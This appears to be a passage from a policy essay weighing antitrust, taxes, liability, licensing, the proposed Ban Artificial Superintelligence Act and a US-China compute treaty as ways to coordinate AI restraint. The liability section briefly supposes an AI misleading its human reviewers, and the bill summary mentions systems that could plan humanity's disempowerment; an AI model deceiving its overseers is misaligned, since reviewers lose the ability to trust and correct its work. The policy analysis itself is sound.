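Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation antitrust law already allows. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks its contributors whether an agreed slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. A science-only agreement would be harder to defend than joint safety work or a slowdown, because it would take away a product customers already use.

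The accusation of "moat-digging" fits a science-only agreement less well than it fits a slowdown. A slowdown could preserve the leading company's advantage, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed one. But if the leader gave up assistants, it would lose more revenue than any other company.

### Taxes and liability

A government could avoid the antitrust problem by changing the payoffs itself, for example by taxing general assistants. If all the payoffs in the original game were taxable profit, a 50% tax on assistants would reduce the payoff for defecting alone from 9 to 4.5, which is less than the 5 for keeping the agreement. But if both developers were already selling assistants, each would still earn 2 after tax and only 1 by stopping alone, so the tax would have to exceed 75% to get them to start an agreement.

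A tax on general assistants is easier to enforce than a ban on secret training, because a company cannot sell to millions of customers in secret. Officials would still have to decide which systems counted as general, and developers would have a strong incentive to describe their assistants as technical tools. The government could spend the revenue on science-only AI, which would raise the payoff for keeping the agreement. But the danger would remain as long as some companies paid the tax and kept selling assistants.

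Liability doesn't require officials to decide what counts as a human model. If science-only AI is safer, its developer will pay less in damages and insurance. Aguirre's proposal for strict liability would strengthen this effect.

Liability is weak because no company can pay for the worst disasters. Suppose a general assistant has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but a developer that could pay at most $500 billion would expect to pay only $500 million a year. Compulsory insurance would help only if the insurers could pay more than the developer. Victims might also find it hard to prove that an AI had misled its reviewers, particularly if the reviewers had approved its work.

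### Licensing and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Under a licensing system, a developer has to get permission before it builds or sells an AI system. Every developer in the country faces the same rule, so a developer does not lose customers to domestic rivals by obeying it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti writes that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

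Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The summary lists no exemption for narrow systems, but most of them would fall outside the definition anyway. A model that predicts protein structures, for example, does not have a broad range of abilities. A filtered model is more likely to meet the definition because it might know enough science and engineering to count as broad. If its developer could cheaply retrain it on text about people, regulators could also argue that it was easy to modify. The pause on advanced AI could stop its development too, whatever subjects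 it covered. The developer would need an explicit exemption, which would require a reliable test for whether a system models people, and no such test exists.

Today's general assistants might meet the first definition. If regulators decide they do, the bill would remove the strict version's main competitors, although that was not its sponsors' purpose.

The penalties are severe enough to deter most companies. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". If that means closing the company, a developer with a payoff of 5 a year would lose about 50 in present value at a 10% discount rate. An 8% chance of detection each year would then cancel out the extra 4 a year the developer would gain by defecting.

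### A treaty between the United States and China

No national law can stop a foreign developer from selling assistants elsewhere or publishing their weights. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a US-Chinese agreement without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up.

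Their proposed treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce this, member countries would find existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Members could respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and with stronger measures if those failed.

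The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for four years, a training run of about 1.2 × 10²² operations could match one that takes 10²⁴ now, and it would be barely large enough to need approval.

Scher and colleagues want to exempt safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. Some strict systems would need an exemption, since training the protein model ESM3 took about 7% more computation than the treaty would permit. AlphaFold's final training run would be much less likely to exceed the limit. A filtered version meant to rival the best assistants would need far more computation than either, so it could be built only if the exemptions also covered large models that reason about all of science.

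The treaty would do little to remove competition for science-only AI, since people could keep using existing assistants. But those assistants would stop improving, while narrow models under the limit could still get better, so technical customers might gradually have more reason to buy both.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. In a small step in that direction, the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei's November essay. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it would not require either country to stop selling any product.
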